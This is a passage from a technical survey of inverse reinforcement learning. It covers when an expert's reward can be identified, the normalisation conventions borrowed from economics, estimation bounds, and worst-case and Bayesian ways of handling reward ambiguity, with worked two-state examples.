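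On a five-by-five grid with a horizon of 15, where each move succeeds 90% of the time, their test finds the reward identifiable. If the agent can never stay in the same cell, the reward is no longer identifiable, because the agent then alternates between black and white cells, as on a chessboard. Identifiability also fails when the agent starts in a strip of cells that it can leave but never re-enter, since the observer can alter the rewards in the strip without changing the policy. As Shehab and colleagues note, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derived a linear-algebraic condition for identifiability in 2023 for infinite-horizon experts who also obey constraints, such as a limit on an expected cost.

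All of this depends on the end of the task. In the two-step example, the agent would behave the same way in every step before the last, however many there were, and $V$ would again be arbitrary for an observer who missed the last step. The observer must also know what the agent expects to receive when the task is over. People and animals rarely face a deadline after which rewards no longer matter.

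### Assuming structure

Knowledge about the form of the reward can replace a second environment. Shehab and colleagues place a burger joint and a charging station on a grid where a wall makes the reward unidentifiable without assumptions about its form. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the distances to the two landmarks, which makes the weights identifiable in all four of their layouts. In three of the layouts, the data also determine the additive constant, because no nonzero weighting of the two distances gives the same value in every cell. If the expert were also rewarded for something other than these distances, the weight on one of the landmarks would be distorted, or no weights would explain the expert's behavior.

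Other work assumes that the reward is simple without saying which features matter. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, study rewards that may change over time, such as those of an agent that explores, gets thirsty and later wants to go home. The ambiguity is worse in this setting, with one free number per state at every step. They look for the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each interval until no reward that is constant over time fits the policy, and then starts a new one. They prove that no other reward consistent with the policy changes fewer times.

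They don't prove that only one reward has that few switches. If the last switch comes one step before the end, for instance, the final reward is determined only up to a constant for each state, because shaping the earlier rewards can compensate for any choice of constants. The method also needs a lot of data. In their grid experiment with 50 steps and 5 switches, it found 1.1 switches on average from 200,000 trajectories, 4.1 from 2 million, and all five from 8 million.

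Their second assumption is that the rewards at different steps are all weighted sums of a few unknown features. The matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step then has low rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of the singular values, a standard convex substitute. In one experiment the method recovered the home and the water source as features more cleanly than the dynamic IRL of Ashwood and colleagues. But many sets of features span the same rewards, and Shehab, Tercan and Ozay aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. A user who doesn't know the true features can't do this.

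Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to many agents with different rewards in one environment, such as commuters who differ in how much they mind cost and crowding. They assume that the logits of the agents' policies, which are log-probabilities relative to a reference action, are mixtures of a few shared patterns. A commuter who never uses one station is then less of a problem, because others do, but the agents who visit each state must together show all the shared patterns. Researchers can test the mixture assumption because it concerns observable choice probabilities, while an assumption about the rewards themselves would be much harder to test. The mixture assumption does not follow from rewards being mixtures of a few features, because policies depend nonlinearly on rewards.

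Pooling fills gaps in the data but does not help determine $V$, because each agent adds its own unknown value function. Tran and colleagues therefore assume that in every state a known weighted average of each agent's rewards equals a known number. Their guarantees on the recovered rewards depend on this normalisation. The low rank only reduces the computation needed to apply it, since the slow calculation is done once per shared pattern instead of once per agent. With 128 agents, their method was up to 13 times as fast as fitting each agent separately.

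### What data can test

Most of the conditions in this section concern only the transitions, so an observer can check them before watching the expert. The assumptions about the reward are harder to test.

| Route to identifiability | Testable from transitions | Assumed about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two environments or discount factors | The rank condition | It is the same in both |
| State-only reward | All states are linked | It ignores the action |
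| Finite horizon | The cycle condition, or the polynomial-time test | It is the same at every step, and the observer knows what follows the last |
| Known features | The polynomial-time test, restricted to the features | It is a weighted sum of them |
| Fewest switches | None | It is the consistent reward that changes least |
| Many related agents | None | A weighted average is known in every state |

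Every route also assumes a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature. Data from a single environment with an infinite horizon cannot refute this assumption because, by the theorem, every policy that plays all actions is soft-optimal for some reward. An expert that acted at random or out of habit would fit the assumption as well as one that planned.

Some of these assumptions become testable when the equations outnumber the unknowns. For a finite horizon, Shehab and colleagues give an exact criterion for whether any fixed reward could have produced the observed sequence of policies, and most sequences do not meet it. Two environments allow a similar check. The example has four equations, but one follows from the other three only if the two policies are compatible. If the expert in the swapped world headed for $s_2$ from $s_1$ 73% of the time and acted as before in $s_2$, no reward could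 explain both policies. The observer would then know that either the reward had changed or the expert was not soft-optimal at the assumed temperature, but not which.

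## The view that a stated convention should select one reward

For a soft-optimal expert in a single environment, the data determine the reward up to one free number per state, the value $V(s)$. A researcher with no second environment and no known structure in the reward can still set these numbers by convention, report the convention and estimate the reward it selects. Economists have done this for decades, and recent papers in statistics and machine learning do the same. Because the convention selects a single reward function from the set, two teams with the same data are estimating the same function and can attach error bars to it.

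### Random shocks and entropy bonuses

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models, which Rust introduced in 1987 in a study of Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher repeatedly decided whether to replace a bus's engine. He did not always make the same choice for buses with the same mileage, and Rust attributed the differences to things that Zurcher could see and the researcher could not.

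The agent in these models picks the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a$, where $\varepsilon_a$ is a private shock that changes at every step. For independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero and unit scale, $\Pr(\varepsilon_a\le x)=\exp(-e^{-x-\kappa})$, where $\kappa\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. Kang proves that this agent matches the soft-optimal agent with temperature 1 by working out the distribution of the largest sum. Since the shocks are independent, the probabilities multiply:

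$$\Pr\Big(\max_a\,[Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a]\le x\Big)=\prod_a\exp\!\big(-e^{Q(s,a)-x-\kappa}\big)=\exp\!\Big(-e^{-x-\kappa}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big).$$

The maximum therefore has the same distribution as a single shock shifted up by $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Its mean is the smooth maximum in the soft Bellman equation, and by a similar integral, the agent chooses each action with the softmax probability $\pi(a|s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. So the two agents have the same Bellman equation, which has a single solution.

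The soft-optimal agent's entropy bonus equals the average shock that the other agent receives by choosing after it has seen the shocks. When that agent picks $a$, the shock attached to $a$ averages $-\log\pi(a|s)$, and averaging this over actions gives the entropy of the policy. In the two-state world with temperature 1, the expert picks the better action 62% of the time, with an average shock of 0.474. It picks the worse action 38% of the time, with an average shock of 0.974, which is higher because the worse action is chosen only when its shock is unusually favourable.

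Rust fitted his model by re-solving the agent's whole planning problem for every candidate reward, which becomes too slow when there are many states. Hotz and Miller (1993) found a faster method. The softmax rule implies $\log\pi(a|s)-\log\pi(b|s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$, so a researcher can estimate differences in value from how often people choose each action.

Economists and IRL researchers have used the model for different purposes. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, point out that economists want one exact reward so that they can simulate, for example, how customers would respond to a coupon. IRL researchers have usually accepted a set of rewards that fit the data, so they have not needed the stronger assumption that economists make.

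### Fixing the reward of one action

The economists' assumption is that in every state $s$ the observer knows the reward $g(s)$ of one action $a_s$, called the anchor action. It might be buying nothing or leaving the engine alone. The softmax rule gives $\lambda\log\pi(a_s|s)=Q(s,a_s)-V(s)$, and by definition $Q(s,a_s)=g(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_s)V(s')$. Combining the two gives

$$V(s)=g(s)-\lambda\log\pi(a_s|s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

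The unknown reward no longer appears, which leaves one linear equation per state. Together these equations have the form of a value equation for an agent that always plays the anchor and receives $g(s)-\lambda\log\pi(a_s|s)$ at each step. For $\gamma<1$ they have exactly one bounded solution $V$, provided the expert's probability of playing the anchor stays above some fixed positive number in every state. The reward then follows from the formula for soft-optimal experts, $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$.

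Suppose a researcher studying the two-state world declares that staying earns zero in both states. The expert stays in $s_1$ with probability 0.3775 and in $s_2$ with probability 0.6225, so

$$V(s_1)=0.974+0.5\,V(s_1)=1.948,\qquad V(s_2)=0.474+0.5\,V(s_2)=0.948.$$

The reward for moving from $s_1$ is then $-0.474+1.948-0.5\times0.948=1$, and the reward for moving from $s_2$ is $-0.974+0.948-0.5\times1.948=-1$. A soft-optimal agent with this reward chooses exactly as the expert does. But the true reward is 1 for every step in $s_2$, whichever action the agent takes there, while the anchored reward is 1 for moving to $s_2$, 0 for staying there and $-1$ for leaving. The anchored reward also gives $s_1$ a higher value than $s_2$, because an agent in $s_1$ can still get the reward for moving, whereas under the true reward $s_2$ has the higher value.

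### Other conventions

An anchor has to be an action that makes sense in every state and that the expert takes often enough to estimate its probability. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, replace it with a condition on the average reward in each state,

$$\sum_a\mu(a|s)\,r(s,a)=g(s),$$

where the researcher chooses both the reference policy $\mu$ and the function $g$. They call this an affine normalisation. If $\mu$ always plays one action, the condition is an anchor, and the action may differ from state to state. If $\mu$ plays all actions equally often and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. A researcher can also fix the long-run value of the reference policy at a known function $h$, by setting $g(s)=h(s)-\gamma\sum_a\mu(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)h(s')$. In medicine, for instance, $\mu$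 could be standard care and $h$ its historical results.

To see that the condition selects exactly one reward, average the formula for $r$ over $\mu$ and set the result equal to $g$. This gives

$$V(s)=g(s)-\lambda\sum_a\mu(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)+\gamma\sum_a\mu(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s'),$$

which is again a value equation with a single solution.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, avoid reference actions altogether. Of all the rewards that explain the expert, they select the one with the smallest average square,

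$$\min_V\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big)^2\Big],$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the expert visits in the long run. The minimum is unique because the shaping term $V-\gamma PV$ can't vanish unless $V$ does. Its root mean square is at least $1-\gamma$ times that of $V$. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the rule requires. In every state, the average reward that the expert earns must equal $\gamma$ times the average reward of the step that brought it there. It is hard to think of an agent whose aims would satisfy this condition for any reason of its own. Belomestny and colleagues themselves write that their rule picks a representative of the compatible rewards and does not remove the ambiguity.

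All the rewards below lead to the same soft-optimal expert in the two-state world.

| Convention | stay in $s_1$ | move from $s_1$ | stay in $s_2$ | move from $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true reward) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Staying earns zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Moving earns zero | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Rewards in each state sum to zero | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Least squares | −0.37 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.17 |

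### Estimating the chosen reward

With the convention settled, the remaining problem is statistical. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut split it into two standard tasks. The first is classification, in which any method that predicts the expert's action from the state supplies an estimate of $\log\pi$. The second is to evaluate the reference policy $\mu$ as if the reward were $\log\pi-g$ (with the temperature set to 1). For this they use fitted Q-evaluation, a series of regressions. Each round predicts the quantity

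$$\log\hat\pi(a|s)-g(s)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s')\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

from the current state and action, using the $\hat Q$ of the round before. The selected reward is then $\hat Q(s,a)$ minus its average under $\mu$, plus $g(s)$. The regressions use the recorded next states directly, so nobody has to model the transitions.

After enough rounds, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, the root-mean-square error of the reward is at most

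$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\bigg(\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}+\sqrt{\frac{d_{\mathcal F}}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{d_{\mathcal U}}{p\,n}}\bigg).$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded transitions, $d_{\mathcal F}$ and $d_{\mathcal U}$ measure the complexity of the regression and classification models, and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is the error the regression model would make even with unlimited data. Every action has probability at least $p$, so $p$ is small and the last term is large when the expert is nearly deterministic. The factor $C$ describes how well the data cover what the reference policy would do. If that policy always plays an action that the expert takes 1% of the time, $C$ is at least 100. The convention therefore affects accuracy as well as meaning, and an anchor that the expert rarely plays can be a poor choice even if it is well motivated.

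The experiments show the same effect. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut compared their method with DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method that learns its anchor values only from the transitions in which the expert played the anchor. With 200 recorded trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for their method. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. When they increased the number of actions from 5 to 40, which cut the number of times the expert played the anchor from about 6,400 to about 800, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 and theirs stayed below 0.5.

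In another test, they added a second dataset that recorded states and outcomes but not actions. If the same kind of expert produced both datasets, the average outcome in a state is the average reward under the expert's policy, so the second dataset supplies $g$ with $\mu=\pi$. With 20 actions and 5,000 extra trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for their own method with an anchor. With only 100 extra trajectories, there was no improvement. In all these simulations, the true reward satisfied the conventions that the methods used, so it makes sense to measure error against it. Otherwise, more data would have brought the estimates closer to the wrong function.

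Kang and colleagues estimate everything at once, by choosing $Q$ to minimise the sum of two losses:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_Q(a|s)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1\{a=a_s\}\Big(g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_Q(s')\,|\,s,a\big]-Q(s,a)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $V_Q(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, and $\pi_Q$ is the softmax policy for $Q$. The first loss is behavioural cloning, and the second enforces the Bellman equation at the anchor. They prove that the sum has a unique minimiser on the states the expert reaches, and conclude that imitation, which needs only the first loss, is strictly the easier problem.

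The second loss squares a term that contains an average over next states, but each recorded transition has only one next state. Using the observed state instead of the average adds $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V_Q(s')$ to the loss. Suppose the anchor led to $s_2$ one time in ten and to $s_1$ otherwise, and the values of the two states differed by 1. The extra term would be $0.25\times0.09\approx0.02$ regardless of the amount of data, and it would push the estimated values closer together. Kang and colleagues remove the bias by training a second model to predict $V_Q(s')$ and subtracting its squared error, which estimates this variance.

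Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between the two models. The combined loss is not convex, but they prove that its slope is steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum, so gradient descent does not stall at a bad solution. The proof assumes that the model class contains the true $Q$ and that the parameters can adjust the predictions at different data points independently, as they can in sufficiently wide neural networks. The statistical error falls as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ samples, and the optimisation error as $T^{-1/4}$ with $T$ gradient steps. In simulations of Rust's bus problem, including a version with a very large state space, GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods.

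For the least-squares reward, Belomestny and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of their own estimator. If the expert's $Q$ is $\beta$-smooth in a $d$-dimensional state (roughly, has $\beta$ bounded derivatives), the squared error is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

$$\Big(\frac{\lambda^2 A\,\tau}{N}\Big)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where $N$ is the length of the recording, $A$ is the number of actions and $\tau$ measures how quickly the expert's behaviour forgets its starting point. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent. With $\beta=2$ and 4 state variables, halving the squared error takes 4 times as much data. With 20 state variables it takes 64 times as much.

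The upper bound has no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because selecting the smallest reward is an orthogonal projection, which never makes an error longer. The bound assumes that the computer can carry out the projection exactly, which requires knowing the transitions and the expert's long-run visit frequencies. Belomestny and colleagues also give a version that works from the recording alone, but its bound includes the factor. Their lower bound concerns rewards whose state function is fixed in advance, so it measures the difficulty of learning the policy, not of finding the least-squares $V$.

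### What a convention cannot tell us

A convention is not evidence about what the agent wants, however accurate the estimate. Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", because for every policy that plays all actions, exactly one reward both explains the policy and satisfies the assumption. The assumption therefore rules out no such behaviour, so no such behaviour can support it. A neuroscientist who used the second row of the table above would report that the mouse likes travelling to $s_2$ and is indifferent to being there. A colleague who used the third row would report that it likes resting in $s_2$ and dislikes resting in $s_1$. Both would be describing the same data, and a larger sample would make each of them more confident without showing which report is right.

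The usual reply is that many useful conclusions are the same under every convention. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove this for comparisons between policies. Any two rewards that explain the expert differ by shaping, which leaves differences in return between policies unchanged. In the two-state world, an agent that moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and stays there has a return of 1, and an agent that never leaves $s_1$ has a return of 0, under both the true reward and the reward that makes staying worth zero. Under the log-policy reward, their returns are $-0.948$ and $-1.948$, which also differ by 1.

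The same argument covers some predictions about behaviour after a change. If a platform removes an option, all compatible rewards give the same new choice probabilities for the expert. This also holds if the platform adds a known bonus to some actions, because shaping cancels no matter what else the reward contains. However, the bonus must be in the reward's units. Choices alone determine only the ratio of reward to temperature, so predicting the effect of a five-dollar coupon requires knowing how much reward a dollar is worth.

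| Question | Depends on the convention? |
|---|---|
| How often will the expert choose each action? | No |
| Which of two policies is better for the expert, and by how much? | No |
| What will the expert do if an action disappears or gains a known bonus? | No |
| How much is one policy worth on its own? | Yes |
| What is the reward for a given action in a given state? | Yes |
| What will the expert do under different transitions or a different discount factor? | Yes, in general |

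Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to estimate quantities of this kind with valid confidence intervals. Plugging a flexible estimate of the policy into a formula usually leaves a bias that shrinks too slowly for this. They calculate how a small error in the policy or the transitions would change the answer, estimate that change from the data and add it as a correction. The corrected estimator has a normally distributed error of order $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ trajectories, with the smallest variance that any regular method can achieve. This requires the error in the estimated log-policy to fall faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and the expert to play every action with a probability above some fixed level. In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for the value of a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent that replans. The 95% intervals contained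 the true value 97.0% of the time for the fixed policy and 94.3% for the replanning agent. With 2,500 trajectories, coverage for the replanning agent was only 90%.

They then returned to two classic economic datasets and obtained results that need no convention. The first dataset covers 731 illnesses among employed Americans in 1987, in which each person decided daily whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. Removing the option of a doctor's visit in the first three days reduces expected discounted visits by about 0.22 per illness. The second covers the contraceptive choices of 2,104 couples. Removing sterilisation as an option leaves expected births almost unchanged, because the couples who would have chosen it mostly switch to temporary contraception.

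The restriction raises the patients' average discounted reward by an estimated 0.38 with a discount factor of 0.90. This average can rise even though patients have fewer options because it leaves out the private shocks. Once the shocks are counted, losing an option can never make the agent better off.

Van der Laan and colleagues also computed rewards for the patients under the convention that going to work without seeing a doctor has zero reward in every state. On the first day of illness, the estimated reward for staying at home without a visit is 0.18 at an assumed discount factor of 0.90, 0.46 at 0.95 and 0.86 at 0.99. Over the same range, the estimated gain from the restriction changes only from 0.38 to 0.41. The convention also assumes that working is equally pleasant on every day of an illness. If it is less pleasant on some days, the difference appears in the estimated rewards for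 the other actions.

The reply to the objection is correct, but it weakens the case for having a convention. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-policy reward, which needs no convention, gives the right answer to every policy comparison in the table. A researcher needs a normalised reward only for questions whose answers depend on the normalisation. Kang and colleagues argue, for instance, that a reward identified under a suitable normalisation lets a firm predict behaviour after the environment's transitions change. This is true if the anchor's reward is what the researcher declared. They consider an arbitrary anchor good enough for reproducing the expert's policy, but it does not support that prediction.

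The convention is best justified when it records something the researcher knows from another source. Kang treats replacing the engine as the anchor in Rust's problem, because the price of a new engine is part of the specification and does not have to be inferred from Zurcher's choices. The extra outcome data in the experiment with two datasets play the same role, since they measure the average reward in each state. In both cases the normalisation is a factual claim that someone could check against a price list or better outcome data. A researcher who later finds a better-supported normalisation need not refit the model, because the estimated policy and the transitions are enough to convert one normalised reward into another.

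## The view that remaining ambiguity should be carried into the decision

A user with a particular task can keep every reward consistent with the observed behavior, work out how much the differences between them matter for that task, and decide accordingly. A convention selects one reward before the task is specified. Keeping every reward suits someone who cannot collect more data and does not believe any of the assumptions that would single out one reward. A hospital that has only last year's records, for instance, can't add demonstrators as Kim and colleagues do.

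Most IRL algorithms return one feasible reward, and the user plans with it as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli object that nothing justifies choosing that reward over the other feasible ones, and that the user gets no estimate of how large the resulting loss could be.

### Measuring what the ambiguity costs

Their framework describes a problem by its feedback and its application. Feedback is any statement that restricts the true reward, such as "this policy is optimal" or "this policy falls at most $t$ short of optimal". It can also be a comparison. If someone watches recordings of two drivers and says which of them drives better, this gives information about the viewer's reward, not the drivers'. The feasible set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the rewards that satisfy every statement, so additional feedback can only shrink it.

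An application consists of the options $x$ the user could deploy and a loss $L(r,x)$, which is what the user would lose by deploying $x$ if $r$ were the true reward. For planning in a new environment, $x$ is a policy and the loss is how far its return falls below the best possible there. For judging how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, $x$ is a number and the loss is its distance from the true difference between their returns.

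The true reward is somewhere in $\mathcal{R}$, so the loss from deploying $x$ is at most the largest $L(r,x)$ over that set. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the $x$ for which this maximum is smallest. The loss that remains is

$$\mathcal{I}=\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;L(r,x),$$

which they call the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application. The same demonstrations can have an uninformativeness of zero for imitation and a large one for a different task.

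They illustrate the idea with a single choice among three actions, where two rewards are feasible. The first reward gives 1 to action $a_1$ and 0 to the others. The second gives $1-\Delta$ to $a_1$, 1 to $a_2$ and 0 to $a_3$. An all-or-nothing test of whether the ambiguity is harmless would fail here, because the best action differs between the two rewards. But if $\Delta$ is small, $a_1$ is nearly best under both. With $\Delta=0.1$, the options compare as follows.

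| Choice | Loss under the first reward | Loss under the second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always $a_1$ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always $a_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally often | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| $a_1$ 91% of the time, otherwise $a_2$ | 0.091 | 0.091 |

A method that picks an arbitrary feasible reward could pick the second reward, play $a_2$ and lose 1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest the equal mixture, but with their numbers it does worse than always playing $a_1$. The policy that minimizes the worst-case loss plays $a_1$ with probability $1/(1+\Delta)$ and loses $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$ under either reward.

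Sometimes the decision is which reward to deploy, for instance because someone else will do the planning. The best choice may then lie outside the feasible set. Suppose one feasible reward gives actions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ values of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Planning with either one loses 1 if the other is true. Planning with a reward that ranks $a_3$ first loses 0.5 whichever is true, but neither feasible reward ranks $a_3$ first, and no average of the two makes it the only best action.

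How much this improves on an arbitrary feasible reward depends on the loss. If the loss is a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, the worst-case loss can fall by at most half. With Euclidean distance between rewards, it falls by at least 29%. With the loss from planning, it can fall from the largest possible return, $H$, to zero.

### Bounding a preference

Rob-ReL, the algorithm that Lazzati and Metelli built on this framework, estimates how much someone prefers one policy, $\pi_1$, to another, $\pi_2$. For a candidate reward $r$, this preference is $J(r,\pi_1)-J(r,\pi_2)$. Let $m$ and $M$ be the smallest and largest values of this difference over the feasible set. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, $(M+m)/2$, and that error, which is the uninformativeness, is $(M-m)/2$.

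A computer can find both ends efficiently because the difference in returns is linear in the reward and the constraints are convex. The constraints from comparisons are linear. The constraint that a demonstrator falls at most $t$ short of optimal is convex because the best achievable return is a maximum of linear functions. Rob-ReL uses a standard method for convex problems, alternating small updates to the reward with small updates to the weights that penalize constraint violations.

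With finite data, the algorithm uses estimated policies and transitions. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, its error is at most $\mathcal{I}+\epsilon$ and the uninformativeness it reports is within $\epsilon$ of the true value. This requires on the order of $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\xi^2)$ trajectories per policy, up to logarithmic factors, plus additional trajectories to explore the environments in which the demonstrators acted. At least one reward must satisfy every constraint by a margin of $\xi$.

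An exactly optimal expert leaves no such margin, since no policy can beat the optimal return. The theorem therefore covers the original IRL problem only if the user relaxes the problem to let the expert fall short of the optimal return by some $t>0$. The trajectory count is also high, at about a billion before constants for 12 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and both $\epsilon$ and $\xi$ equal to 0.1.

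Their experiment avoids these statistical problems by giving the algorithm the exact policies and transitions. An agent drives for five steps along a three-lane road, where each position may hold a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. A simulated person, Alice, values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1, a triangle at 0.2 and an empty position at 0. The task is to estimate how much more Alice likes a policy that always steers right than one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39.

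Rob-ReL receives one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between trajectories, all consistent with Alice's values, but not the values themselves. The feasible differences range from −0.62 to 1.02, so it outputs 0.2 with a worst-case error of 0.82. Its actual error is 0.19. A method that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by 1.64, if that reward was at one end of the range and the true one at the other.

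The range includes zero, so after six pieces of feedback the algorithm cannot tell which policy Alice prefers. But the range can be used to calculate how much another question would help. Asking her directly would cut the range at zero, reducing the worst-case error to 0.51 if she preferred steering right and to 0.31 otherwise. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing feedback this way, by asking for whatever would reduce the uninformativeness most if the answer were the least helpful one.

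### Averaging over rewards

The worst-case rule gives no weight to how plausible each reward is. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead start from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that expresses what the observer believes before seeing any behaviour. The expert model gives the probability of the demonstrations under each reward, and Bayes' rule combines this with the prior to produce a posterior distribution. They then choose whatever has the smallest expected loss under the posterior.

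A good prior is needed even with unlimited data, because the data only confine the posterior to the feasible set. The prior alone determines the relative weights of the reward functions within that set.

In a later paper on taking an expert's behaviour to new environments, Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they treat the feasible set. Best-case methods plan with any feasible reward and succeed if it happens to be the right one. Worst-case methods minimise the largest loss. Average-case methods, which include Ramachandran and Amir's, give each reward a weight $w(r)$ and minimise

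$$\int_{\mathcal{R}}w(r)\,\big[J^*(r)-J(r,\pi)\big]\,dr,$$

where the returns are those of the new environment. The first term in the bracket does not depend on $\pi$. The second is linear in $r$, so the integral can move inside it, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\bar r,\pi),\qquad \bar r=\int_{\mathcal{R}}w(r)\,r\,dr.$$

Minimising the average loss over infinitely many rewards is therefore the same as planning once with their weighted mean. This also holds when the new environment limits the use of a resource, such as time or fuel. In the three-action example, equal weights give a mean reward of 0.95 for $a_1$ and 0.5 for $a_2$, so the average-case rule always plays $a_1$.

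### Looking for a neutral prior

An observer with no beliefs about the reward needs a prior that adds as few assumptions as possible. Ramachandran and Amir proposed one that treats all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior makes some behaviours more likely than others.

Their example has two states with two actions each. In $s_1$, the agent can stay or go to $s_2$, and in $s_2$ both actions keep it there. When the discount factor is close to 1, staying in $s_1$ and choosing the first action in $s_2$ is optimal only if the reward for staying is at least that of the first action in $s_2$, which is at least that of the second. The three rewards are independent and uniform, so this policy has probability 1/6, rather than the 1/4 it would have if the four deterministic policies were equally likely. The two policies that leave $s_1$ have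 probability 1/3 each, because an agent in $s_2$ can choose the better of two random rewards, while an agent that stays in $s_1$ gets only one.

To remove the imbalance, Lazzati and Metelli write each feasible reward as values plus penalties and put bounds on those instead of on the reward entries. Using the same bounds for every policy would still give unequal volumes, because converting values and penalties into rewards scales the volume by $|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)|$, which depends on the policy. In the two-state world of the earlier sections, this factor is 0.25 for an agent that always stays and 0.75 for one that always moves. Lazzati and Metelli therefore let the values range more widely for policies with a small factor, which makes the volumes equal for all deterministic policies. Soft-optimal and softmax experts need no correction because their factor does not depend on the policy.

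The mean reward under the new prior, which they call the centroid, has a simple form because the values range symmetrically around zero. They therefore average to zero, and so do the shaping terms. For an optimal expert, this leaves each wrong action with the same average penalty. The centroids below are in convenient units, and the last column shows them for the two-state world, where both random experts pick the better action 62% of the time.

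| Expert model | Centroid in states the expert visits | Better and worse action |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for the others | 1 and 0 |
| Soft-optimal | Log of the action's probability | −0.474 and −0.974 |
| Softmax over optimal action values | Log of the action's probability relative to the likeliest action's | 0 and −0.5 |

If an optimal expert never visits a state, each of the $A$ actions there gets $1/A$. The other two formulas assume that the expert visits every state. The soft-optimal centroid is the log-policy reward that van der Laan and colleagues use to compare policies.

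The centroid helps the learner that saw an expert stay in $s_2$ and then had to start in $s_1$. It assigns a reward of 1 to staying in $s_2$ and 0.5 to each action in $s_1$. Moving at once is worth $0.5+0.5\times2=1.5$, and staying in $s_1$ forever is worth 1, so the learner moves, as it should under the true reward. In general, the centroid makes states that the expert visited attractive.

An observer can estimate the centroid from recordings alone, without knowing the transitions. For an optimal expert, the observer only needs to list the states visited and the actions taken. If the expert visits 10 states, each in at least 10% of trajectories, 53 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. The centroid is harder to estimate for a soft-optimal expert, because the observer has to estimate the logarithms of small probabilities. With 10 states, 4 actions, a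 smallest action probability of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the corresponding bound is about 10 million trajectories. An error of $\epsilon$ in the centroid's entries changes the best achievable value under it by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

Lazzati and Metelli tried the method on a ten-by-ten grid in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. In the new environment the moves are reversed, so that "left" moves the agent right, and in some runs certain cells are forbidden. For all three expert models, the resulting policy is close to one that matches the expert's frequencies of states and actions as nearly as the new environment allows. The main difference is that the centroid treats all visited states alike, while the matching policy gives more weight to those the expert visited often. Because the comparison covers only behaviour, it leaves open how much of the expert's true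 reward either policy would earn.

### Where each rule goes wrong

Whether the learner should repeat the expert's actions depends on why the expert took them. Suppose an optimal expert moved from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and stayed there, and the learner then starts in $s_1$, where the effects of the two actions are now swapped. The centroid reward assigns 1 to "move" in $s_1$, so the learner chooses "move" forever and never leaves. It earns 0 under the true reward, whereas it would have earned 1 by going to $s_2$.

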